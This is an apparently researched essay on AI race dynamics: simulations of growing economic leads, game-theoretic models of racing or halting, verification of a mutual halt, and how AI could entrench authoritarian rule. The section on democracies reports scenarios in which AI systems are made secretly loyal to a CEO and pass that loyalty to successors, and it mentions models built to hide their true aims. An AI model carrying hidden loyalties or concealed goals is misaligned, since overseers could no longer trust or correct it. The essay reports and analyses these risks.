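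In Case 1, two gaps that would each shrink alone can both grow because each widens the other. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so each gap alone would shrink by about a fifth a year, and β and ρ are both 0.3. The leader starts about 10 per cent ahead in technology and deployment, so x and z are both 0.10. At first, catching up removes 0.02 a year from each gap, but the other gap adds 0.03. Both gaps therefore grow by about 10 per cent a year. After 20 years each is about 0.74, and the leader has roughly twice the follower's technology and deployment. If β and ρ were 0.1 instead, both gaps would shrink to about 0.014 in the same time.

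Sytsma gives two conditions for the gaps to close in Case 1. The sum λ₁ + λ₂ must be negative, and the product λ₁λ₂ must be greater than βρ. In the example the sum is −0.4, so the first condition holds. The product is 0.04, which is less than 0.09, so the second fails and the gaps grow. With the weaker cross-effects, βρ is only 0.01 and both conditions hold.

Growth of this kind can be slow. In the example, with fast capital, the leader would be about 4.4 times as rich as the follower after 20 years and a hundred times as rich after about 31 years.

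### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each and drew most of the values at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months. The table shows how often the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower.

| Length of head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
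|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

(The head start is a period of extra growth, so the three-month row does not correspond to a rival whose models are three months behind.)

The hundredfold gap appeared in about half of the runs. In about a fifth, the two sides moved back towards equality, and the length of the head start made almost no difference to that share. In the rest, the conditions for a growing gap held, but the gap grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

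These shares depend heavily on Sytsma's range for λ₁, the effect of a technology lead on its own growth, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so λ₁ was positive in about five eighths of the runs, meaning that a technology lead was assumed to speed its own growth. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. In the other 1,500 or so, where imitation tended to shrink a technology lead, the leader became a hundred times as rich in only 82, or about one in 18.

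The top of that range is a rough guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast, then assumed that half of this progress would count towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain after rivals copied what they could. If only a twentieth remained, the top of the range would be about 0.1 instead of 0.5, and technology leads would be self-reinforcing in only a quarter of the runs. The simulations show that the argument between Bostrom and the sceptics depends mainly on how much of a faster laboratory's progress its rivals can copy, but they do not settle it.

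They also show that a country can pull far ahead without an intelligence explosion. In 80 of the 82 runs, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, ran more AI on it, learned from using that AI and earned still more. If the leader is a hundred times as rich as the follower and spends a tenth of its income on hardware, its hardware spending is ten times the follower's entire income. Only two runs reached a hundredfold gap through the use and improvement of AI alone, because wider use usually led to a hardware shortage first.

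### Acting early or late

Sytsma also tested two ways the follower might still prevent a hundredfold gap once the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial combines limits on the leader's chips with other measures to slow its research and data-centre construction. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have appeared within the 20 years.

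| Response | Technology lead feeds itself | Technology lead does not feed itself |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Even strong denial usually failed against a self-reinforcing technology lead, and where it failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of only 1.3 years. Strong denial worked about a quarter of the time when the follower began much earlier. Denial worked far better against a lead built on income and hardware, but those results rest on only about 80 runs.

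Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs in which a technology lead helps the leader get further ahead. In the other runs, force matters a great deal, since strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial and was only slightly less successful when it began somewhat later.

A follower also has to control something the leader needs. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines. If a Chinese company got ahead despite those restrictions, the United States would have less left to withhold.

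### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can do every kind of human work, that countries can deploy it reliably and that it stays under control. Each assumption favors the leader. Hospitals, armies and ministries may take years to change how they work, however good the AI is. An accident might force the leader to switch its systems off, and a leader that lost control of its AI would no longer have an advantage. Sytsma also examines what happens if AI cannot fully replace people. Extra AI then adds less to output while human work remains important, but a decisive economic advantage is still possible.

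The simulations also leave out trade. Trade might narrow the gap by spreading tools and know-how, as in Davidson's example of the German factories, or widen it if the follower found it easier to buy the leader's AI than to develop its own. The strength of each effect also stays the same throughout a simulation, although a country that falls further behind has more to copy. If catching up got easier as the gap grew, the gap might level off at some very large size instead of growing without limit.

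A hundredfold gap in income might not lead to military or political domination. Sytsma leaves this question open, and Fearon's example of North Korea suggests that a poor country with nuclear weapons could still resist invasion. But it might have to buy its medicines, machines and software on the leader's terms.

### Signs that a lead is growing

Sytsma recommends watching the strength of the feedback rather than waiting for a milestone such as AGI. For technology, the best sign would be how long rivals take to reproduce a new ability, measured on private tests and including unreleased models where possible. A constant three-month lag would not be reassuring if progress were speeding up, so evaluators would also have to measure the difference in what the systems can do.

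The figures to watch on deployment and hardware are how fast businesses hand work over to AI, how much heavy use improves the next model, and how much of the income from AI goes into new chips and data centres. A rise in the leader's share of the world's new computing power would be a warning sign, especially if the leader was paying for it from AI profits rather than borrowed money. A ban by the leading government on its companies selling their best AI abroad would be another, since Davidson thinks a lead is unlikely to last without one.

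On the military side, if nuclear powers began to hide more of their weapons or build new ways of delivering them, they might be losing confidence in their ability to retaliate. That would not prove that anyone could disarm them, and if Fearon is right, the new weapons would restore the balance.

None of these signs would be conclusive early on, when a 10 per cent gap that will close looks much like one that will grow. In the simulations with self-feeding technology, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, but the follower had its best chance of preventing it long before then.

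## Does rivalry force states to race?

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if governments think the danger of racing is small compared with the prize. In the standard version of the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent. Advocates of racing often apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that if the United States holds back, China will carry on, so America must race even though everyone would be safer if nobody did.

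### Two states and one choice

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race to superhuman AI or halt. Each state gets +10 for winning, −10 for losing and 0 if both halt. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the average payoff is 0. Any race also exposes both states to an expected loss from disaster, d. For example, a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −100 makes d equal to 4. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The table shows one state's expected payoffs.

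| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State halts** | 0 | −10 − d |
| **State races** | 10 − d | −d |

If d is 4, racing is better whatever the rival does. A state that races gets 6 instead of 0 if the rival halts, and −4 instead of −14 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and end up with −4, though both would have had 0 if they had halted. The same happens whenever d is below 10.

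If d is 14, a state whose rival has halted would get −4 by racing, so it does better to halt too. If its rival is racing, it faces the disaster cost anyway, and it gets −14 by racing and −24 by halting. Both halting and both racing are now stable outcomes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Katzke and Futerman, who set out the Manhattan trap, call the AI race a trust dilemma for the same reason.

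In this example, halting is the better bet if the state thinks the chance that its rival will halt is greater than 10/d, so a larger d means it needs less trust. It must be about 71 per cent sure if d is 14, but only 25 per cent sure if d is 40.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, points out that how bad losing would be does not affect whether a mutual halt is stable. A state whose rival has halted can keep the status quo or make a risky attempt to win, and in neither case can it lose to the rival. The halt is stable if the chance that the attempt ends in disaster is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad the disaster would be. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance has to exceed only 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, only 1 per cent.

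Fear of losing still matters because it makes wrongly trusting a rival more harmful. If losing were worth −30 in the example, a state with d at 14 would need to be 83 per cent sure that its rival had stopped, rather than 71 per cent. An American government that dreads a Chinese victory could still want a mutual halt, but it would want better proof that China had stopped.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If one racing state created a harm of 14 and two created a harm of 28, joining a rival in the race would give a state a payoff of −28 and staying out would give it −24, so it would do better to halt even if its rival kept racing.

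### When cheating pays

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach similar results for a choice of speed. They assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and that each chooses either a careful pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerated rival. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c when AGI arrives. Each country then accelerates whatever the other does if:

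(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is how much accelerating improves a country's odds, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the left side is 20. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 20, but if c is higher, the outcome is stable whether both develop carefully or both accelerate.

The three researchers, who work at RAND, also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The probability that it does not arrive in a given round is p. The countries can now agree to go carefully and to punish any cheating by accelerating for good. If the profits from AI along the way are left out, the agreement holds when:

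c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

Suppose c is 10 and the other numbers are as before, so that the countries would race if they chose only once. A country that cheats gains 20 if AGI arrives before the other country responds, but it loses 10 from the race it sets off. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in that time is more than one half. If the chance is 10 per cent, the country gains an average of 2 by cheating and loses 10.

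A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating and react, so quick detection can keep two countries to an agreement they would otherwise break. But an agreement gets harder to keep as AGI gets closer, because a month of undetected cheating becomes more likely to be decisive. Abraham and colleagues add that restraint is easier when careful development earns good profits in the meantime.

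The researchers give both countries the same payoffs and beliefs, which real governments may not have. If the United States put c at 25 and China put it at 5, China would accelerate whatever the United States did, and the United States would then accelerate too. The researchers also acknowledge that coming second might be an advantage, for instance if the follower could learn from the leader's mistakes. (RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy and other donors, some of which also fund work on catastrophic risks. It says donors have no influence on its findings.) A follow-up paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that risks which accumulate as AI advances could give rivals reason to cooperate on limiting its spread.

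### When one side is ahead

The United States and China are not equally close to superhuman AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes this gap into account and argues that self-interest could still lead both to accept a moratorium. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

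In their model, a safe victory is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and disaster is worth −C. W measures the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a halted one has none. Racing improves a state's odds, but by less if σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology, is large. A state prefers to halt alongside a halted rival if:

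C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

L is its chance of losing when both states make the same choice. It prefers to halt even if the rival races when:

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these values for how bad a disaster would have to be, compared with a victory worth 1.

| State's chance of winning if both choose alike | To halt if the rival halts | To halt even if the rival races |
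|---|---|---|
| 88% (far ahead) | Any cost | 1.4 |
| 50% (level) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 12% (far behind) | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppose both governments put C at 2. If neither is ahead, both can keep to a halt, though each would race if it expected the other to. If one is far ahead, the leader halts whatever the other does, but the one behind races because cutting corners is its best hope of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this second case "Subversion".

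That result is at odds with Anthropic's expectation that Beijing will become more willing to talk once the United States has a large and lasting lead. In this model, a bigger lead makes the trailing state harder to satisfy, unless it also becomes more afraid of disaster. Reducing W to 0.7 or doubling σ also makes a halt easier. Either change halves the cost at which evenly matched rivals can keep to a mutual halt, from 1.6 to 0.8.

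The model overstates the benefits of a moratorium, however. In its formulas, when both states halt, one of them still wins, and the winner's AI is certain to be safe. A real moratorium would leave both without superhuman AI for as long as it lasted, and some danger might remain when it ended.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more damaging. They point to a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain a few days later. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so policy can move in the opposite direction from expert and public opinion.

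### How careful are the racers?

States that race still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that choice. Each of n teams has a randomly drawn ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team whose ability minus its safety level is highest builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

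A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster. The safety level that the teams settle on, up to a maximum of 1, depends on what they know:

- If nobody knows any team's ability, every team chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own ability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
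- If everyone knows everyone's ability, the best team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1, which means a team can gain as much by abandoning safety as by having the greatest possible ability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
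| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the danger because a team that hates its rival will take more risks to stop it from winning. Adding teams usually raises the danger too. But if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability, adding teams can lower it, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to gamble. A higher μ always lowers the danger. With two bitter enemies and μ at 2, the three figures fall to 0, 33 and 42 per cent.

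Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that more information made the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a strong team that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut corners. A team without this information cannot tell whether it needs to do either. The percentages follow from a simple scoring rule, and none of the teams can choose to stop, so they are not forecasts. But they suggest that spying, and even well-meant openness about how capable each side's models are, could make a close race more reckless.

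### Where the story of a race came from

In all these models, a state's choice depends on what it believes about its rival and the prize. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that mainly American actors built up the belief in a race for dominance. He calls it a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Well before AGI became a common subject in Washington, his paper with Cave, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and could raise the risk of conflict. The paper also acknowledged that the talk reflected real changes, including China's ambitious plans.

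In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors completed *When the chips are down*, a study of technology companies' influence, and one of them set out its argument in Transformer. American fears of Chinese AI rose sharply in 2017, when China published its national AI plan. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

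Military contractors used the same argument. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang told the president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that America "must win the AI war". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done.

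The case against the companies does not depend on their being insincere, since a company can believe in the danger and still benefit from that belief. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the race a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them their government's patronage. Transformer has interests of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutes that the Transformer article says shaped the Biden administration's chip controls.

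American companies may have done the most to spread the story of an AI race, but that doesn't mean they invented it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes a barely controlled race between two superpowers, alongside another between companies, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. China's leading companies have said they want AGI or superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, answered calls for a moratorium by pointing to Alibaba's $53 billion investment plan. In March 2026 the Chinese government put AGI into its new five-year plan, promising to "explore development paths" towards it.

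The wording is cautious, and China has not pooled its computing power as a national AGI project would probably require. Several of its best-known AI scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a true AGI would need a body to act in the physical world. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The evidence fits the view that China's companies want superhuman AI but its government has not made winning it the national goal.

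The American story already seems to affect debate in China. Washington declared a race for "global dominance" in the first line of its 2025 AI Action Plan. Sacks was in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### What rivalry has done to policy

American companies have repeatedly cited the race with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group with funding from Meta, later made the same argument against state AI laws in general. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in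 its proposals for Trump's AI plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

Chip policy is harder to explain as the result of a race. Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but by the end of the year it had approved the H20 and then the much stronger H200, with a quarter of the H200 revenue going to the US government. The Next Web reported that H200 sales and AI guardrails were on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In November Washington tightened its restrictions again. A government that was sure the first country with superhuman AI would rule the rest would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build it in return for a share of the revenue.

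Some officials see selling chips to China as a way to compete with it. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that America wins if the world runs on American technology, and that China would otherwise build its own chips. Anthropic cites the same rivalry as a reason to withhold them. Competition with China evidently leaves governments a good deal of choice, since their advisers have used it to justify both policies.

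In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo thinks the chip controls themselves did much to damage cooperation on safety, because no worldwide rules can work without China. He also notes that in 2017 Dario Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei now proposes keeping a lead and using it to slow down.

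The US and Chinese governments have nevertheless started to talk. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, both said they would set up a channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

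Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a more specific commitment the next day, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Earlier in the year, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

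Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account, records an agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the commitment on military AI would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer weighed an AI's recommendation or simply approved it. The commitment also does not stop either country from building a more capable system.

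The talks may go no further for some time. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi gives up little by taking this position, since a country that is behind has less to lose from rules that slow everyone down.

On 30 November Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could help governments trust one another, but a compact on those four subjects would not by itself limit how capable AI becomes.

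### What would make a mutual halt credible?

If the danger is great enough for a mutual halt to be stable, neither side wants to cheat as long as it is sure the other won't. The LessWrong post concludes that a treaty would then need only verification, in principle, and no enforcement. If the danger is smaller, the treaty also needs a threat, most obviously that the race will resume. In both cases, each side has to detect cheating before the cheater can finish building the AI.

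Large data centres are the easiest thing to check, because they show up in satellite images. Governments can also count advanced chips as they leave the few factories that make them, though smuggling makes the count less reliable.

It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. A company could train a frontier model in about 100 days on 29,000 H100 chips, roughly a tenth of the capacity of the first Colossus data centre in Memphis. If the other nine tenths served ordinary customers, satellite images would not reveal the training run. To enforce a limit on training runs, inspectors would need access to the data centres or reliable monitoring devices on the chips.

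A complete shutdown of large data centres would be easier to verify than a limit on training, because idle centres use little electricity and give off little heat. But a shutdown would also switch off the AI that companies and hospitals rely on, so governments would be more likely to accept a limit on training.

Satellites and chip counts don't reveal new algorithms or unreleased models. Evaluators working inside AI companies might discover both, as long as the companies didn't hide them. But a government might let foreigners inspect its commercial laboratories and still keep them out of its military ones. Better AI could eventually help. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might monitor arms control agreements and enable countries to make binding commitments, though each side would first have to trust the AI that did the monitoring.

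Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that inspectors should be careful about what they report. If inspectors told Beijing exactly how far ahead the American models were, or told Washington that China had almost caught up, they might tempt one side to cut corners. They could avoid this by reporting only whether each country had kept to the limit and keeping test scores confidential.

The two countries would also have to decide whether to keep their idle data centres ready for use or dismantle them. If both kept them ready, each could respond quickly to cheating, so the cheat would gain less, but either could also start cheating sooner. If they dismantled them, cheating would take longer to prepare and be easier to spot, but the honest side would need longer to catch up. Treaties to share wealth could reduce the temptation to cheat by making it less bad to come second.

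A government must also be able to stop its own companies. While Trump opposes strict regulation at home, he can't credibly promise China that American laboratories will halt. Beijing has more power over its companies, but Washington would find it harder to tell whether Beijing had used that power. A law that let American officials stop a training run would therefore be useful in negotiations, even if they never used it.

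## Would control by an authoritarian state be worse?

A government deciding whether to race or accept a halt must judge how bad losing would be. In the earlier example, holding back became the better choice once Chinese domination was rated only a third as bad as losing control of the AI. Most people in this debate expect a Chinese victory to be worse than an American one, mainly because of what superhuman AI could do for a dictatorship. Some of their reasons also apply to democracies.

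### Ruling without enforcers

Every ruler so far has needed other people to carry out orders. Soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and censors can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners put tanks on the streets of Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues, as Aschenbrenner did, that AI could remove this limit on rulers by letting them replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to them.

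Superhuman AI would let an authoritarian state close off the usual ways in which regimes end. War, resistance and failed succession have typically brought down totalitarian states, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the risk. Regimes also fall when their own officers change sides. An officer considering this watches the others, because being the last to stay loyal is as dangerous as being the first to disobey. Once enough officers waver, the rest follow quickly, but this cannot happen in an army of robots trained to obey one person.

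Ordinary people would also find it harder to revolt. AI could read everybody's messages and pick out the organisers before a crowd formed. Strikes would lose their force too, because the ruler could replace the strikers with AI.

A dictator's death has often been the best chance of change, as it was in China after Mao died in 1976. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime could prevent such change by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal model and continually replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The ruler would still have to decide whom the copies should obey after he died. An heir with full authority over them could change course, but nobody could do so if the ruler had bound them to his own written instructions.

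Only outsiders could then end the regime, and if it had used its lead to dominate other countries, no outsider would be strong enough to do so. This is lock-in, a political order so secure that nothing inside can change it.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. People obey partly because they fear punishment or believe in a cause, and AI agents have neither motive, so a regime cannot rely on their loyalty. Automation would also leave the regime with many redundant and disaffected citizens.

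The AI's loyalty is a problem for a ruler who wants to hold power permanently, because he must first align the AI with his own aims. If he knew he had failed, he would have to keep his human enforcers, and if he wrongly thought he had succeeded, he might lose control of the AI. Disaffected citizens would be most dangerous to him during the transition, after he had put them out of work but while he still needed human police.

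Nobody has a good estimate of how likely lock-in is. One rough calculation discussed by people who study these risks gives about 1 in 30,000. It multiplies a 10 per cent chance that AI ever gives its controller a decisive edge, a 3 per cent chance that the controller is or becomes a totalitarian state, and a 1 per cent chance that such a state can make its rule permanent. Critics think the result is far too low. The 1 per cent figure is the hardest to defend if AI can replace enforcers, and raising it to 50 per cent would make the result about 1 in 670.

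### What AI already does for the Chinese state

The best evidence that AI helps a government keep order comes from police purchases in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined nearly three million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified those in which security agencies bought facial recognition. They compared these purchases with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that news outlets reported in China between 2014 and 2020.

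Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies) went with a rise in purchases of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

It was harder to find out whether the technology reduced unrest. The places with the most unrest bought the most AI, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. They compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in places with more and less police AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras halved that effect.

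Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that police surveillance, rather than more modern local government in general, reduced the unrest. Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs, which is a small step towards replacing human enforcers.

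The study has limits. In its simplest version, the one-quarter effect narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, though it meets it once the researchers adjust for population differences. The unrest figures come from news reports about a country that censors news. Local governments also chose how much AI to buy, so the places that bought a lot may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. Most importantly, reducing local protests falls far short of making a regime impossible to remove. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

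They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Two years after winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Many of these were for commercial customers.

That result conflicts with an old reason for optimism, the "king's dilemma" described in Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025). Tight control stifles innovation, but a ruler who loosens it risks losing power. China has so far avoided the choice by letting scientists and companies work fairly freely while the party keeps political control. If it can keep doing this, other countries cannot expect dictatorship to slow its AI research.

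The harshest documented use of this technology is in Xinjiang, in western China, where the government has subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2019) describes how researchers reverse-engineered a phone app that officials use to connect to a policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The system gathers data about people and flags those it rates as potential threats. Human Rights Watch found that officials detain some of the people flagged and send them to political education camps.

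The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity (UN, *China responsible for serious human rights violations in Xinjiang province*). The Chinese government has said that its surveillance there is necessary to prevent terrorism and help the economy grow (Taipei Times, 2019). The campaign still needed a great many police officers and camp guards, who used the software to identify people to investigate.

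Newer systems have more influence over officials' decisions. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model used by prosecutors in Shanghai. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the model recommends prison must explain why and fill in an approval form, so officials can no longer be lenient quietly. In Xinjiang, early versions of the policing platform wrongly rated some people as high risk, but the police had orders to follow the platform without question.

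Ryan and colleagues work for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, paid for their study. Not all of their findings are alarming. AI now does much of China's online censorship, but more than 100 job advertisements show that companies still hire people to catch satire and coded speech. The state is paying for models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial models handle these languages poorly. The researchers think AI has increased existing dangers in the courts rather than created new ones.

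### Could a democracy go the same way?

Replacing people with obedient machines would also make it easier to overthrow a democracy. Forethought expects the main threat to come from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and describes how each might use AI to take power.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country that fears a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The president openly insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but do not specify which takes priority. When the president gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

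Once AI systems did most of an AI company's research, its chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until the armed forces were using systems that would turn against them. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide their true aims until they can act on them.

A few people might also keep the best AI for themselves and use millions of copies to plan a coup, design weapons or hack military robots. They might not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

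Forethought thinks the danger of a coup is much greater if one project is far ahead of the rest, and it advises governments not to merge their AI projects unless they must to reduce other risks. A single national project meant to beat China would therefore also be the easiest to use for a coup.

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* points out that mature democracies almost never have coups and rarely decline all the way into dictatorship. That history gives some reassurance, but in the past anyone who wanted to seize power needed a lot of helpers. The record doesn't show how well courts and elections would hold up against someone who didn't need many helpers.

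Democracy could also weaken without a coup. Governments have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because such people work and pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but AI could change the economy several times between them. Hadshar also describes ways the outcome might be better. For example, competition could keep several companies roughly level, and AI could help citizens monitor their governments.

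A state can use authoritarian methods without having an authoritarian constitution. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) therefore looks in every kind of state for authoritarian practices, such as weakening the institutions that hold rulers to account. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) criticises democracies for having no clear idea of how to use AI to strengthen democracy. It also criticises American companies for often accommodating authoritarian governments abroad.

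The United States and China would still start from very different positions. An American president who wanted AI that obeyed only him would have to get past Congress, the courts, the press and the company that built it. China's ruling party already directs the police, prosecutors and judges. This democratic advantage would be greatest if lawmakers decide whom military and police AI must obey before it replaces the people who can now refuse an order.

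### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has tested how far a democratic government can command an AI company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

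Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

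So the company could refuse the government in public, sue it, win one case and stay in business. Chinese business leaders have much less protection. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for months after he criticised financial regulators in 2020.

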